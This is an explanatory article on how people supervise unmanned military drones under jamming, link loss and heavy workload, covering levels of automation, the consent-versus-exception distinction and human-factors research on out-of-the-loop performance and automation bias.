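# Human supervision of unmanned military systems under jamming, deception and heavy task load

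## How people control unmanned vehicles

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, boat, submarine or ground vehicle with no one aboard. An operator at a control station tells it where to go, watches what its sensors show and steps in when something goes wrong. A radio, satellite or cable data link carries commands to the vehicle and sensor data back. The vehicle, station, link and operators together make up an unmanned system. How much the operator can do varies a lot, even within a few minutes of one flight.

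*The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (The New York Times, 2025) recounts a 2025 Ukrainian attack in which a pilot with the call sign Lipa and a navigator, Bober, set out to hit a warehouse that a Russian drone team seemed to have moved into. Another pilot had already failed twice with ordinary quadcopters because Russian jammers stopped them. Lipa flew a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter whose software can finish an attack alone.

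Lipa steered the Bumblebee drone toward the building. On the way he could turn, climb, look again or give up, and Bober could check the camera picture against a digital map before agreeing that they had the right building. Lipa then locked the target and flipped a switch, and the software flew the descent. His role was now limited to that single approval, unless a further command could still reach the drone. The signal dropped during the dive, and after that neither man could control the drone. A second drone livestreamed the Bumblebee hitting an outer wall and exploding.

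In a test flight described in the same account, Janusz, a pilot for the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics, locked similar software onto a moving car and took his hands off the controller. The drone dived almost to the windshield before Janusz switched back to manual piloting and banked away. He did the same on the next pass. The software controlled the dive in both flights, but Janusz had a working link and could override it.

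### The control loop

Every arrangement of this kind runs through the same cycle:

1. Sensors on the vehicle record something, such as a camera picture, a position or a battery level.
2. The data link carries the data to the control station. This direction is the downlink.
3. The operator perceives the data, works out what they mean and decides what to do.
4. The link carries a command back to the vehicle. This direction is the uplink.
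5. The vehicle acts, its sensors record the result, and the cycle starts again.

The third step depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator at a screen lacks most of the sounds, motion and wide view available to someone on board. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) summarise a NATO group's work on unmanned vehicles in *Two Chapters of Technical Report*. They describe a "keyhole perspective" that comes from too little bandwidth or incomplete sensor coverage and can make decisions worse. They also point out that a crew on the ground may have more bandwidth and more sources of information than a crew in a cockpit, which can help if the displays make the extra information usable.

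The cycle takes time. Suppose a warning appears on the screen. The operator needs some seconds to understand it and choose, the command needs time to travel, and the vehicle needs time to respond. An intervention can work only if

T > t(person) + t(uplink) + t(vehicle)

where T is the time available to intervene, counted from the first warning to the moment the action can no longer be stopped. Any delay on the downlink has already used up part of the chance, because the warning arrives late. NORDA's software could at first fly the last 400 metres of an attack alone, and by summer 2025 the last 2,000. At an assumed speed of 20 metres a second, the dive grows from 20 seconds to 100. With a sound link that gives the pilot much longer to change his mind. With a broken one it means 100 seconds in which nobody can.

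If the downlink fails, the operator may still be able to send commands but receives no data from the vehicle to guide them. If the uplink fails, the operator can see trouble coming but cannot act on it. Lost link is the state in which vehicle and operator can no longer exchange usable data. PilotsCafe's *Lost Link (LL)* reproduces the wording of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which says the aircraft then performs "a predictable or planned maneuver". FAA's *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) uses a separate term, flyaway, for an aircraft that the pilot cannot control and that is not behaving in a predictable or planned way. The two may seem much alike at the control station, since no command works in either case.

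### From radio control to supervisory control

Radio remote control is older than the aeroplane. Nikola Tesla steered a model boat by radio in New York in 1898. The theory of how people do such work came from nuclear laboratories, undersea work and spaceflight. *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, by the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan, traces modern teleoperation to Argonne National Laboratory around 1945. Raymond Goertz developed mechanical arms there that copied an operator's hand movements, so that a person could handle radioactive material from outside a sealed cell. Electric and hydraulic drives soon replaced the mechanical linkages, and adding closed-circuit television let the operator work from any distance. The US Navy fitted such arms to submarines, and offshore oil firms used them in place of divers.

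Teleoperation is continuous remote steering by a person who reacts to what the vehicle's sensors show. By 1965 laboratory experiments had shown how badly people steer through a time delay, and the Surveyor spacecraft then demonstrated the problem on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so an operator on Earth sees the effect of a command at least 2.6 seconds after sending it. One way to cope is to make a small movement, stop, and wait for the picture to catch up before moving again, which is safe but very slow.

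In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control as a way around the delay. A person sends the machine goals, constraints, plans and instructions for contingencies, watches it carry them out and intervenes when needed. The machine sends back reports of progress and difficulties, with raw sensor data on request. A computer at the far end makes fast corrections in its own loop, so the delay affects only the slower loop through the person. Sheridan notes that the method has advantages even without a delay, when avoiding a collision or keeping hold of an object requires quicker reactions than the distant operator can provide.

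A manipulator that researchers at MIT designed in the late 1970s shows how an operator and a computer can divide the work. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed the gripper on the nut and stored a short program. The computer then ran the program, which made the gripper grip the nut, turn it and pull. If the pull met more than a set force, the nut was still on the bolt, and the program repeated these steps. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick, or halt everything with a stop button.

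Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how the work of operating undersea vehicles changes with how much the computer does. Later scales of autonomy also use this approach. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, places this work in a longer shift between 1940 and 1985. Researchers moved from designing displays and controls to modelling the whole control loop mathematically, including the person, and then to computers that help the operator decide or carry out the decision. Sheridan thought the hard question was how humans and robots should cooperate, and he disliked framing the matter as one against the other. He considered the understanding of that cooperation "very primitive".

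### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the person's role with three phrases. A person *in* the loop must approve an action before it happens. A person *on* the loop can stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. A person *out of* the loop can do neither.

These labels fit a particular action at a particular moment much better than they fit a vehicle. Lipa was in the loop for the choice of building, and Janusz was on the loop during each dive. After the Bumblebee lost its signal, Lipa was out of the loop for the rest of the attack, although it was the same drone on the same flight. Describing a product as having "a human in the loop" therefore leaves out most of what a reviewer needs to know, which is what action the human approves and how long before it takes effect.

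Writers also use the "loop" terms loosely. In the debate over autonomous weapons, "humans in the loop" often covers target approval, the power to abort and a switch that shuts the system down. Human-factors researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they have full formal authority but have lost track of what the automation is doing. Draper and colleagues use the phrase this way and warn that operators who rely almost fully on automation will be overloaded when something abnormal happens.

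At the end of 2025, The New York Times reported that no publicly known drone in the war in Ukraine automated every step of a combat mission. Small Wars Journal has since reported a one-off test that went further, although Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Drones that a person flies all the way remained far more common in 2025 and caused most of the wounds.

### Why decisions move to the machine

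Three pressures push decisions out of the operator's hands: a degraded link, an adversary's interference, and several layers of tasks at once.

Even with no enemy nearby, a link can be poor because hills and the curve of the Earth block radio, bandwidth is limited, and signals take time to arrive. When the operator's corrections would arrive too late or not at all, the designer has to enable the vehicle to make them itself. Draper and colleagues say that degraded communications, whether from sunspots or jamming, must not keep the aircraft from completing its mission within its rules of engagement. Their example of such a rule is that the aircraft may use force only with the human operator's authorisation. These requirements are hard to reconcile, because a vehicle with no link can keep flying but cannot request authorisation. It must either hold its fire or rely on authorisation given earlier,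 while the link still worked, as with Lipa's switch.

Adversaries deliberately make supervision harder through jamming and spoofing. Jamming is interference that blocks a signal. Reuters reported in November 2025 that jamming which cuts drones off from their pilots had become ubiquitous at the front in Ukraine. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver accepts as true. It can be worse for a supervisor than jamming, because a jammed video feed at least looks broken, while a spoofed position looks normal on the screen and the operator makes decisions based on it. Designers respond by having the vehicle rely on its own sensors, so onboard systems determine where the vehicle is or which object is the target. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reports a warning from the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov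 that the drones can navigate by stored images of the terrain, which makes them less dependent on satellite signals that Ukraine can disrupt.

An alternative to more autonomy under jamming is for the drone to trail a fibre-optic cable, which has no radio signal to jam and lets the pilot steer to the end. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that such drones now make up 70% of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. A claim that jamming left no choice but to hand the attack over to the drone is therefore open to question, because a cable might have worked instead.

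The last pressure is the operator's own workload. Someone who flies one vehicle can attend to its course, its camera and its purpose. When one person has several vehicles and several missions, software has to take over the flying and the sensors so that the person can look after the goals. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, describe a US Defense Department plan of this sort, in which one user and a set of automated tools would do the work of two or three people. They were wary of it because the vehicles would improve, but the supervisors would have the same limited attention and memory as today's operators. Adding automation to watch the automation is not a simple remedy, since it gives the supervisor one more system to monitor.

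Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that armed forces want automation partly to sense, decide and act faster than the opponent, and that requiring a person to approve each step reduces that advantage.

### Holding the role and changing the outcome

Supervision is effective when the supervisor could change the outcome. It is nominal when someone has the role, and may even be sitting at the station, but cannot influence what happens next. After the signal dropped, Lipa was only nominally the pilot of the Bumblebee.

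Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give the most usable account of what effective supervision takes. They write about high-risk AI in general and name four conditions. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that would make a relevant difference. The person also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know which action would reduce it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose that action and carry it through, which can fail when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning the person wants to reduce the risk. An observer who can only watch fails the first condition. So does someone with what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an abort key on a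 console with no uplink.

Time is a factor in all four. In a review of definitions of "meaningful human control", Hepworth and colleagues find that the power to intervene counts as such control only if the system gives the operator enough time to understand the information and decide. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, cites earlier research to warn that time pressure and complexity may leave such oversight "more formal than meaningful".

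Operators' sense of being in charge does not reliably show how accurate their decisions are. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. Those with only one selectable action made the most accurate decisions, because the system had already removed the wrong ones. They also felt less responsible for a crash than the other participants did, and less as though they had caused it.

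In the last emergency, Faas and colleagues arranged for every action to end in a crash. People with two, four or six choices felt more responsible for losing the drone than people with one, although nobody could have saved it. The participants were volunteers who were not presumed to have flying experience, and nothing real was at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to military crews. But because people can feel in control when they are not, that feeling is poor evidence that they have control.

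Hepworth and colleagues would object to this emphasis on intervention. They argue that an adversary will attack any link that direct control depends on, and that it makes little sense to build autonomous machines and then have humans constantly correct them. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which a commander states the purpose and the limits and the machine acts within them, much as a trusted subordinate would. They add that people remain responsible, because a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of such a system.

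A person can shape an outcome before launch, and for some missions this may be the only chance, but that does not mean anyone can change the outcome later. A commander who sets limits at 9:00 has effective control over those limits, given what the commander knows at the time. If the link is gone when a bus pulls up beside the target at 9:10, the only human control is the decision made at 9:00. That may be enough for a fixed target such as a warehouse wall, but it may not be for a car on a road.

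## Recording which decisions belong to the person and which to the machine

The commander who sets limits at 9:00 and the pilot who can break off a dive at 9:10 control different decisions. Calling the drone "semi-autonomous" doesn't specify which decisions either person controls. To arrange supervision or check it afterwards, someone has to write down who makes each decision and under what conditions. Engineers first used a single scale for this.

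### Ten levels

Sheridan and Verplank included such a scale in their 1978 report on undersea vehicles. Their table ran to three pages, and later writers usually cut it down. Atyabi, MahmoudZadeh and Nefti-Meziani (2020), in *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems*, give a short version:

1. The operator does everything.
2. The computer offers a set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options down.
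4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves.
6. The computer gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the operator.
8. The computer acts and informs the operator only if asked.
9. The computer acts and informs the operator only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the operator.

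Some steps between levels change much more than others. At levels 2 to 4 the computer only advises. At level 5 it acts only if the operator agrees, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator objects in time, so a drone moved from level 5 to level 6 will act even if the operator is attending to something else. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the computer reports to the operator afterwards.

### One drone, several levels

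Giving the whole vehicle a single level of automation hides which decisions the operator controls. Suppose a drone flies its own route and reports each turn afterwards, which is level 7, but drops a bomb only if the operator approves, which is level 5. The average is 6. A drone that asks permission for every turn and drops bombs without asking also averages 6. Level 6 means the operator has a limited time to veto an action, and neither drone works that way.

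Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a way round this. They divide a task into four stages and let the designer choose a level for each:

- Information acquisition: collecting data, for instance by pointing a camera.
- Information analysis: working out what the data mean.
- Decision: choosing what to do.
- Action: carrying out the choice.

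A strike drone might run its camera and label vehicles almost unaided, leave the choice of target to the operator, and then fly the attack by itself. Its level of automation is high for those three stages and low for the decision. Recording the four levels separately is far more informative than recording their average.

But the stages affect one another. If the software finds five trucks and displays only one, the operator can select only that truck. The record would still show a human decision, just as people supervising the simulated delivery drone nominally had a choice when the software had left only one action selectable. A reviewer therefore has to check what the analysis stage removed before the operator saw the display.

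Some scales do not distinguish a steered vehicle from an independent one. Atyabi and colleagues tried three scales on an imaginary underwater vehicle that had to travel between four points through strong currents and obstacles. In one version the vehicle replanned its own mission, in another the operator rearranged the tasks, and in the last the operator steered throughout. They concluded that none of the scales properly captured the differences. All three versions got identical scores on a Draper Laboratory scale, because it counts what the vehicle can do regardless of where the ability comes from. On another scale, the steered vehicle's score assumed a constant and reliable link, which is unlikely under water, and the versions would behave very differently if the link failed.

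### Adding the mission and the surroundings

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) rates an unmanned system on three axes: the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and independence from humans. Huang and colleagues argue that independence means little unless one also knows how hard the job is. A washing machine, for example, needs no help during a wash cycle, but few people would call it highly autonomous. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sponsored the work, and members of the armed services and their contractors took part.

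Each axis has its own measures, and those for independence include the share of mission time the operator spends intervening. On a reference scale from 0 to 10, at level 4 the person approves decisions and interacts with the machine for 36% to 65% of the time. At level 7, the person sets strategic goals, is kept informed by the machine, and interacts with it for 6% to 35% of the time.

For the environment, one proposed measure is a ratio:

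difficulty = possible choices ÷ correct choices

On a flat, empty field a ground robot can safely go in any direction, so the ratio of available choices to correct ones is 1. If only one direction in eight is safe, the ratio is 8, and if no choice is correct, it is infinite. The ratio doesn't measure how hard the correct choice is to carry out. A railway and a tunnel through rubble can both score 1, so Huang and colleagues grade that difficulty separately.

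ALFUS also treats jamming and communication dropouts as part of the environment, which makes it more useful for contested missions than a scale that assumes a perfect link. But under jamming, the measure of intervention time can overstate a drone's independence. Say an operator steers a drone for 30 minutes of a 60-minute mission, a share of 50%. If jamming cuts the operator off after 6 minutes of the next 60-minute mission and the drone flies on alone, the share falls to 10%. The drone moves from the band around level 4 to the band around level 7, although its capabilities haven't changed. A reviewer who sees a high score for independence should check whether the operator was able to intervene.

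Huang and colleagues thought that combining the axes into a single index was probably an over-simplification, and they left open whether scores of 5, 5 and 5 are comparable with 2, 5 and 8, which also add up to 15. Averaging within an axis can also mislead, because a vehicle that perceives poorly may be unable to carry out complex tactics however good its planning software is. They suggested using the lower score in such cases. They also noted that a system's level may change during a mission, but had not settled how to record this.

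### The argument over abandoning levels

Five years later, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, told the department to stop using levels of autonomy. The board had reviewed many studies of levels that the department had paid for, and found them of little help to designers. Its main objection was that levels focus attention on the computer, when the result depends on how the computer and its operator work together.

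Levels also wrongly imply that a vehicle stays at one setting for a whole mission. A vehicle performs several functions at once, some with a human in the loop and some without, so it can be at several levels at the same time. The division of decisions between person and machine also changes between takeoff, search and landing, and it looks different to a vehicle operator than to the commander who assigns missions to many vehicles.

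According to the Defense Science Board, the levels had also done practical damage. The armed services had turned them into roadmaps in which each new product was expected to move up a level. Developers then concentrated on the functions needed for that level and neglected the displays that let an operator confirm what the machine was doing. The Board thought this produced brittle designs, which work in the expected conditions but fail in others, and then need more people to keep them going. It cites drone patrols as a case of staffing out of control: planners had expected 20 orbits, demand rose to 85 around the clock, and a single combat air patrol could need 170 people. These figures are good evidence that demand exceeded the plan, but weaker evidence that the levels did harm.

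The Board wanted designers to assign each function explicitly to the person or the computer, and to examine who in the chain of command uses the resulting design, how the division changes over the mission, and what the design gives up for its benefits. For example, software that follows a plan very efficiently may fail to detect that the plan no longer fits the situation. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a Pentagon briefing for industry, repeated the Board's definition of autonomy and its framework, so the advice influenced at least what the Pentagon presented.

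Defenders of the scales can fairly reply that the Board was attacking a misuse of them. The Board itself says that Sheridan meant his levels as terms for describing what is happening between person and machine at a given time, and that others misread them as a scale for rating whole vehicles. Parasuraman and colleagues had already separated the stages in 2000, and Huang and colleagues had renamed their central concept from "levels of autonomy" to "contextual autonomous capability" before the Board began its work.

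Before levels of automation were introduced, designers traditionally gave each task either to the human or to the machine, according to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The paper argues for intermediate levels because they keep the operator involved, which may help the operator stay aware of the situation. Researchers have continued to debate such frameworks. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special issue of a human-factors journal that opens with a paper by David Kaber of North Carolina State University on the presumptions behind them.

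The Board is right to object to a single number for a whole vehicle, but its objection is much weaker against a level assigned to one function under stated conditions. For example, "Release: level 5 with a good link" is a quick and fairly precise way to record that the operator must approve release when the link is good.

The Board also overstated human control when it assured commanders that "all systems are supervised by humans to some degree". A drone cut off by jamming may have no human supervision until it returns. The Board offered this reassurance because it had a brief to find more uses for autonomy and worried that talk of levels of autonomy frightened commanders.

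### What the operator's silence means

Level 5 corresponds to management by consent, in which the operator is in the loop and the machine acts only with the operator's approval. Level 6 corresponds to management by exception, in which the operator is on the loop and the machine acts unless the operator stops it.

When a drone receives no reply, the operator may agree, be busy with another drone, have missed the message, or have sent a reply that never arrived. The drone often cannot tell which. It treats any silence as a no under consent and as a yes under exception.

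Jamming prevents a strike that needs the operator's consent. But if the drone works by exception, striking unless the operator vetoes it, jamming blocks the veto and the strike goes ahead, even if the operator has just noticed that the target is wrong. The people running the jammer may not know that they are blocking a veto.

Delays in the link also shorten the time an operator has to veto. If the drone allows 10 seconds for a veto, and the warning and the reply each take 1 second to travel, the operator has 8 seconds to read, think and press the button. If the link drops out for 12 seconds at a time, the whole period can pass during one outage. A designer could start the countdown only after the operator's station confirms it has received the warning. This would stop the countdown from running when the warning never arrived, but the operator could still be looking elsewhere, or the link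 could fail before the reply gets through.

Management by exception, in which the machine acts unless the operator objects, is still the better rule for many functions. A drone that is about to hit a mast should climb without asking. It makes sense for the operator's silence to lead to the outcome that is easier to undo. An unnecessary climb uses only a little battery, but a bomb can't be taken back, so the machine should not release one without approval.

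The record should also state what an approval covers. The operator might approve an attack on a particular truck now, or on any truck within a certain square kilometre until 9:30. In the second case, the operator has approved a description, and the software decides which trucks fit it. If the operator then watches the drone and can only call off individual attacks, those attacks run by exception, even if they are recorded as running by consent.

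### A table for one drone

A hypothetical reconnaissance and strike drone has a camera, one unguided bomb and one operator. It flies a stored route, and its software marks vehicles in the picture. It can attack only with the operator's consent. Once the operator approves a target, the drone makes a 40-second attack run and releases the bomb, and the operator can call off the attack at any time before the release. An intermittent link occasionally carries still pictures and short commands but not live video, and with no link, nothing gets through in either direction.

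| Function | Good link | Intermittent link | No link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Machine; operator can change the route | Machine; route changes wait for contact | Machine |
| Search | Operator points the camera; machine marks vehicles | Machine points the camera, marks vehicles and sends stills | Machine; it stores the pictures |
| Identification | Operator, from live video | Operator, from stills that may be out of date | Nobody |
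| Target choice | Operator | Operator, from the vehicles in the stills | Nobody |
| Release | Machine, after the operator approves | Machine, if an approval arrives | Nobody can approve; machine completes a run already approved |
| Abort | Operator, until release | Operator, if the command arrives in time | Nobody |

Only search passes to the machine as the link gets worse. The operator and the machine share it when the link is good, and then the machine gradually takes over the camera. The machine handles navigation throughout, but the operator gradually loses the ability to correct it. Eventually, neither the operator nor the machine handles identification, target choice, abort or the approval of any new release.

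The empty cells have very different consequences. If nobody can choose a target or approve an attack, the drone attacks nothing new, and the mission is delayed or fails. If nobody can abort, an attack already under way will continue. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a parked truck and the link fails 15 seconds into the run. Five seconds later, a bus stops beside the truck. The drone releases the bomb at 40 seconds, and nobody could have stopped it during the last 25. A log of the attack would correctly show that a person identified the target, chose it and approved the release.

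The designer could fill the empty abort cell by having the drone cancel its run whenever it loses the link. The machine would then decide when to abort, but an enemy could stop every attack by jamming the link. Alternatively, the software could cancel the run if it detects people or vehicles near the target, but it would then be doing part of the identification assigned to the operator in the table.

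A small edit could change the release row from consent to exception. With a good link, the machine would then release the bomb unless the operator vetoed it, but with no link the operator would have no chance to veto. If the designer also gave the machine identification and target choice in the last column, the drone could find and attack a new target while out of contact, which may bring it under the rules for autonomous weapons.

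The operator's work also needs recording. A text from HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, divides supervision into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening when necessary and learning from experience. On this drone, the operator can plan and program before launch, but monitoring, diagnosis and intervention all depend on the link. The record should therefore include the pre-launch instructions next to the table.

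A table for a real drone also needs a column for a link that fails in only one direction. If the operator still had live video but the uplink had failed, they would see the bus arrive and press the abort button, but the command would not reach the drone and the bomb would still fall.

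## Why supervisors miss failures when automation does more

An operator with a sound link and a working abort key may still let a bad attack go ahead. To stop it during the hypothetical strike drone's 40-second run, the operator must look at the right part of the picture and conclude that the software has made a mistake. Both become harder as the software does more of the work, especially if the software is usually reliable.

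*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervisors miss failures when automation does more, drawing on chemical plants and similar industries. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of other tasks. The operator usually still has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Someone who has been running the process by hand can do this fairly well, but someone who has only been watching often can't.

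People who supervise automation are slower to detect a failure and to take over than people who were doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Drifting attention, missing knowledge, faded skill and excessive trust can each cause it, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Attention drifts from a process that rarely fails

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She concludes that people cannot do the basic job of watching for rare faults, and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and the operator will watch a reliable alarm no better than a reliable process.

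In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge was sceptical of the usual ways to keep operators alert. Plants made operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Adding artificial failures would give operators more to detect but would also teach them not to trust the system. In one study she cites, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

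Automation can also hide a fault until it is too late to correct. For example, if a drone's wing is damaged, its autopilot may apply more and more rudder to hold a straight course, so the operator sees no change in course. When the rudder reaches its limit, the drone starts to turn, and the operator takes over an aircraft that is already almost impossible to fly. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. People tend to get gradually worse under strain, which engineers often praise as graceful degradation. She thought this was a bad quality to copy in a machine that somebody has to monitor.

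The half-hour limit applies to displays where little happens, so it fits an operator watching a patrol drone follow a stored route much better than a pilot steering a quadcopter towards a building. Drivers of partly automated cars also have to keep watching. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but that findings across the literature are mixed.

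### Someone who did not make a decision knows less about it

According to Bainbridge, a person controlling a process by hand remembers their own predictions and decisions as well as the latest readings, so they know what should happen next. This knowledge takes time to build up. In plants run by hand, operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, while an operator who has to take over a drone halfway through an attack run has a few seconds.

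In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had students do a navigation task with an expert system, software that makes or recommends decisions. They varied how much control the students kept. Then the expert system failed and the students had to decide without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control students had kept strongly affected their awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which students with more automation received decisions rather than working them out.

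The experiment measured decision time in students who had one task and nothing at stake. It supports the mechanism but is weak evidence of how many seconds an experienced drone crew would lose.

Bainbridge also saw that even an alert operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because plants install computers to weigh more factors, faster, than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If software labels a shape in an image as a truck, for example, the operator can check whether it looks like one. This works when the image is clear, but when the image is poor, the label is most likely to be wrong and the operator may have nothing to compare it with.

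In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge argued that if an operator must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. Displays can help, but they can't let a person follow a calculation that is too fast and complex for them.

### Skills fade without practice

Bainbridge points out that physical skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of how far to move a control and when. Experienced operators change a process with few actions and it settles smoothly at its new level, while inexperienced ones overshoot, overcorrect and set it swinging around the target. After monitoring for long enough, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one.

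An unpractised operator has trouble diagnosing faults. If a drone lurches just after a pilot takes over, one with practice can usually tell whether a motor is failing or they pushed the stick too far, but one without it can't be sure and has to correct their own mistakes while looking for a fault in the drone. People also tend to take over when something is already wrong, so an unpractised operator has to handle a situation that needs more skill than usual.

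Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. A drone force could have the same problem if its first supervisors were pilots and their successors had only supervised.

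She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, where this is impractical, practise on a simulator. Simulators can prepare operators only for known faults, so she wanted training to include general problem-solving as well as set procedures. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because a drone that rarely needs help gives its operator little practice.

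A laboratory session is too short for skills to fade, so much of the evidence for skill loss comes from industry and accident inquiries, and even there the cause can be ambiguous. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers who control Patriot air-defence missiles had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Automation may have contributed, but the Army attributed the loss to the choice of what to practise.

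### Trust rises above the machine's reliability

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output without adequate checking, or missing something because the machine did not report it. An operator might approve an attack on a bus because the software labeled it a military truck, or overlook a bus because the software did not mark it.

Even diligent supervisors can miss failures, because checking reliable software rarely turns up a mistake. Suppose the software labels 99 vehicles in 100 correctly and a proper check takes 10 seconds. An operator who checks everything takes about 17 minutes to find one mistake. After several hundred correct labels, many people would start checking less, and the labels they skipped would nearly always be correct. But 99% is an average. The software may do much worse in fog or with a new type of vehicle, and the operator learned to trust it in easier conditions.

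Too little trust also causes problems. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. In an attack by many missiles at once, operators who insist on checking each step may be overwhelmed. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recommends that crews learn through experience when to trust a system and when to look more closely. A general instruction to "trust the system" or "stay vigilant" doesn't teach them this.

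### Measuring the trade-off

If these mechanisms are strong, more automation should improve routine performance but worsen performance when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe their 2014 test of it, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

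The experiments had measured different things in different units, so the meta-analysis used only rank orders. It ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then compared the rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. Without ties, this is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

τ is +1 if performance improves with every step up in automation and −1 if it worsens with every step. Three degrees of automation give three pairs to compare. If performance is better at the higher degree in two pairs and worse in one, τ is (2 − 1) ÷ 3, or about +0.33.

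| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the prediction, although individual results vary a lot. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had one of the steepest declines, with −0.84 for both recovery and awareness. Awareness improved with automation in two of the 11 experiments that measured it. The method counts a small but statistically significant difference the same as a large one, so these figures don't show how much worse people became.

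The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the experiments that included this change, the average for performance after a failure was −0.90. Designers could reasonably take this as a reason to let software mark vehicles but leave the choice of target to the operator. The evidence is limited, however, because only two of the six experiments in that group measured recovery after a failure.

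Most participants in these 18 experiments were students. One experiment used Air Force personnel who were new to the task, and three used experts in realistic simulations, including drone control and air traffic control. The trade-off looked much the same with the experts, but three experiments are too few to show whether training protects people from it.

### Nuclear crews who did not show it

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews worked through a test of the plant's pressure-relief system, by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. During the test, one relief valve stuck open. The crew could deal with this by closing another valve on the same line. The stuck valve caused trouble again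 later, when something else in the plant went wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning found that the crews' awareness rose with automation, although it was predicted to fall. They did not find the expected effects on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test because the valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. An aid that keeps working would not be expected to do harm when another part breaks. They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference, and the study had no measure of routine performance to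 compare with performance during the failures. The crews' own ratings did suggest that higher automation left them more out of the loop.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). To answer the point about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios and again found no effect of automation on response time or performance. Their doubts also came from a series of simulator studies going back to 1997, which they list in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018). In a response to the automation researcher David Kaber, they go further and argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can predict performance in them from laboratory data.

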